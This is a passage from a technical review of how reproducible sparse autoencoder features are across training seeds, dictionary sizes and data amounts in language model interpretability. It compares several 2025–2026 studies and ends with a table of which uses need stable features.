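On synthetic data, the multistep version recovered almost identical codes in every run. On activations from Pythia-160M, it had the lowest error but also the lowest code overlap, slightly below the standard TopK model's. An overlap of 0.375 means that two SAEs share about 22 of their 40 active features. The AbsTopK version was the most stable, with about 31 shared features, but the isometry penalty made its codes less stable.

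The synthetic data favoured the new versions because the researchers generated it from 4,096 random vectors with both positive and negative coefficients, which a TopK SAE cannot represent efficiently. They attribute the poor result on Pythia to optimisation, because the multistep encoder is expressive enough to achieve a low error. They also mention that 4,096 features may be too few. Another possibility is that the activations have no unique sparse description, in which case better optimisation would not help.

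### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M. They trained both SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then matched features one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by dictionary vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

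Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the share was 30%. Larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Unmatched features had worse explanations on average, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its partner in the other SAE responded to fragments inside words. A single training run can therefore miss features a researcher would want to know about. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

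Song and colleagues reply that high consistency is achievable. They measure consistency with the MCC, computed here from the cosines between matched dictionary vectors. For TopK SAEs trained on language model activations, they report a score of about 0.80 and find that features with more similar vectors also have more similar explanations.

The two results are compatible, because one is an average and the other counts features above a threshold. If half the features matched perfectly and the other half had a cosine of 0.6, the average would be 0.80 but only half would be shared. An average of 0.80 is also weak evidence that the codes agree. The TopK SAEs in the table had a dictionary similarity of 0.813 but agreed on only about 23 of 40 active features.

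The papers disagree about which SAEs are most stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU SAEs, which encourage sparsity through a penalty, than with TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues found the opposite in a synthetic test with 16 true features in eight dimensions, where the TopK model scored 0.97 and the ReLU model 0.63. But they gave the TopK model the correct number of features and k, which nobody knows for a real network. The ReLU model's score is also no better than chance, since two sets of 16 random vectors in eight dimensions would score roughly 0.6.

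Their theoretical argument has a similar limitation. It uses a theorem from dictionary learning under which a suitable data set determines the features up to order and scale, provided that an exact k-sparse description exists and different sparse codes always give different activations. The number of examples in the theorem's data set is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features. This is 940,800 for the test's 16 features with k = 3, and about 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ for 4,096 features with k = 40.

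### Unstable features in stable subspaces

A feature found by one SAE may be missing from another because the second SAE does not capture that part of the activations or because it represents the same part with different vectors. To find out which, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they measured how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own vector.

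The average was about 75%, higher than Paulo and Belrose found, partly because this test ignores the encoder and the dictionaries were smaller. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

The unstable features, those that reappeared in at most 5% of runs, were individually less important than stable ones. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Their automatic explanations mentioned substrings more often and phrases less often. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

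Although individual vectors changed from run to run, the unstable features as a group occupied nearly the same subspace each time. This resembles the rotation problem for Gaussian factors, because the data may determine the subspace but not the axes within it.

However, the subspace is large. By the paper's measure of effective dimension, unstable features occupy about 60% of the available dimensions and stable ones about 80%. A random vector would have about 60% of its squared length in a subspace the size of the unstable features', so some overlap between runs is inevitable. Better evidence comes from a classifier that was trained to recognise unstable features by their vectors in one SAE and worked almost as well on another.

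Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from many runs, removed near-duplicates and used the most stable ones to initialise a new SAE. After brief training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. This training made some features less stable, so directions that vary between runs may still be useful for reconstruction.

### The amount of training data

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The activations came from three language models, and the table shows results for one of them, Gemma-2-2B. A strict match meets the criterion of Paulo and Belrose, while "same partner" requires only that the encoder and dictionary vectors lead to the same match. BatchTopK is a version of TopK in which the number of active features can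 vary between inputs.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

By 25 million tokens, the reconstructions were very close to those of the reference, but most features still did not match. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an SAE's features have stopped changing. Results on other tests, such as finding a known concept with a single feature, did not consistently improve with more data.

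The study does not compare two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds, so we cannot tell how much of the remaining disagreement more data would remove. In two of the paper's three examples of matched features, the feature also has the same index in both dictionaries, such as 2782. This would be extremely unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights, so they may have started from the same ones. If they did, the agreement between independent runs could be lower than the table shows.

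Ghosh and colleagues also prove that features learned from a fixed fraction of the data converge to those learned from all of it as the data grow. But they assume that all optimal SAEs have the same features and that training finds an optimum, so the theorem does not show that more data will solve the problem.

### Learning from pairs of texts

Collecting more informative data is another way to obtain stable features. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* applies a sparse autoencoder to the difference between the embeddings of two texts. If embeddings are linear in the concepts, whatever the texts share cancels, and the autoencoder has to encode only what changed.

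Suppose changing a text's sentiment shifts its embedding by a vector s, and changing its tense shifts it by t. One pair of texts differs in sentiment, another in tense and a third in both. A dictionary containing s and t describes the three shifts with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 nonzero coefficients. A dictionary containing s + t and s − t needs 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so preferring sparse codes selects the separate concepts without labels.

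Recovering the concepts only up to a linear map would not be enough for steering. Adding s + t to an embedding to change the sentiment would also change the tense. In general, every learned vector could affect every concept, and undoing the mixture would require pairs that differ in one concept at a time. Recovery up to order and scale avoids this by giving each concept its own vector. Unlike an ordinary SAE, however, the method finds only concepts that vary within the collected pairs.

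### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that instability is compatible with a single true set of features. They assume that every embedding is a sparse combination of vectors from one large dictionary of *atoms*, and that this dictionary satisfies the lower half of the restricted isometry property. If the atoms occur in varied enough combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes the embeddings exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for a single text.

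Real SAEs probably have far fewer features than there are atoms. Peng and colleagues prove that an SAE with a suitable k and a low enough error still recovers the most common atoms in its training data, and that larger SAEs recover more of them. Features for rare atoms may still vary between runs. They tested the theory's three predictions on two embedding models, from Google's Gemini and Nvidia's Nemotron families, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features.

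**Many features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one.** About 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger sizes.

SAEs trained on different texts should share features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE features matched, compared with at most 15% of the directions found by principal component analysis.

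**A general feature that disappears as the SAE grows should eventually return.** In the smallest Gemini SAE, a feature for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of words beginning with "ab". At size 2,048, the figure fell to 24%, because separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had partly replaced it. At size 131,072, it was back to 95%. The temporary drop did not occur when the researchers allowed more active features (a higher k) in the smaller SAEs, so it may be due mainly to k being too low.

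The third prediction is the most distinctive, because researchers had generally expected features to keep splitting as SAEs grow. The first two are easier to satisfy. If the frequency of an atom is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of atoms the theorem guarantees will be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary size, so a result far below 70% would also have been consistent with the theory. Common patterns in the texts might produce recurring features even in a model that has no atoms. Repeating the tests on an embedding model with random weights would help to rule this out.

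The theory offers an explanation for the lower overlap in larger dictionaries. A larger dictionary may contain more shared features but also many rare ones that differ between runs. The shared 30% of the Llama dictionary, for instance, is about 39,000 features, more than the entire dictionary for Pythia-160M.

### Which uses need stable features

An unstable feature can still be useful. Someone who finds a feature that detects spam can save that SAE, test the feature on new messages and use it even if no other training run would find it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) likewise observe in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that a feature can help control a model even when the explanation of how it works is wrong.

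Stability does not guarantee usefulness either. AbsTopK had the most stable codes on Pythia-160M but came last on three of the four practical tests that Nelson and colleagues ran, although most of the differences were small. Researchers should also compare both kinds of SAE with simpler methods. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark for controlling the language of a model's output. A direction computed from average activations scored 84.5 on it and a similar method using SAE features scored 42.3, though the two methods edited different layers.

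What has to be reproducible depends on the use:

| Use | What must agree between runs |
|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses that researchers then test by other means | Nothing |
| Detecting or steering something with one saved SAE | Nothing, if tests on new data confirm that it works |
| Removing a whole group of related directions | The subspace |
| Reusing labels after training a new SAE | The dictionary |
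| Listing the concepts that are active for a particular input | The dictionary and the codes |
| Claiming that a network has no feature for some concept | The dictionary and the codes, with evidence that the SAE misses nothing |

The later uses in the table require agreement between runs, but agreement is not sufficient, because an SAE could repeatedly find a feature that the network never uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, advise researchers to report stability across seeds along with reconstruction error, and to describe SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

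The last use is the most demanding, and it matters for AI safety because some researchers have hoped that a complete list of a model's features would let them verify that the model will never lie. Current methods are far from producing such a list. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia, about a third of the features found in one run were missing from all the others.
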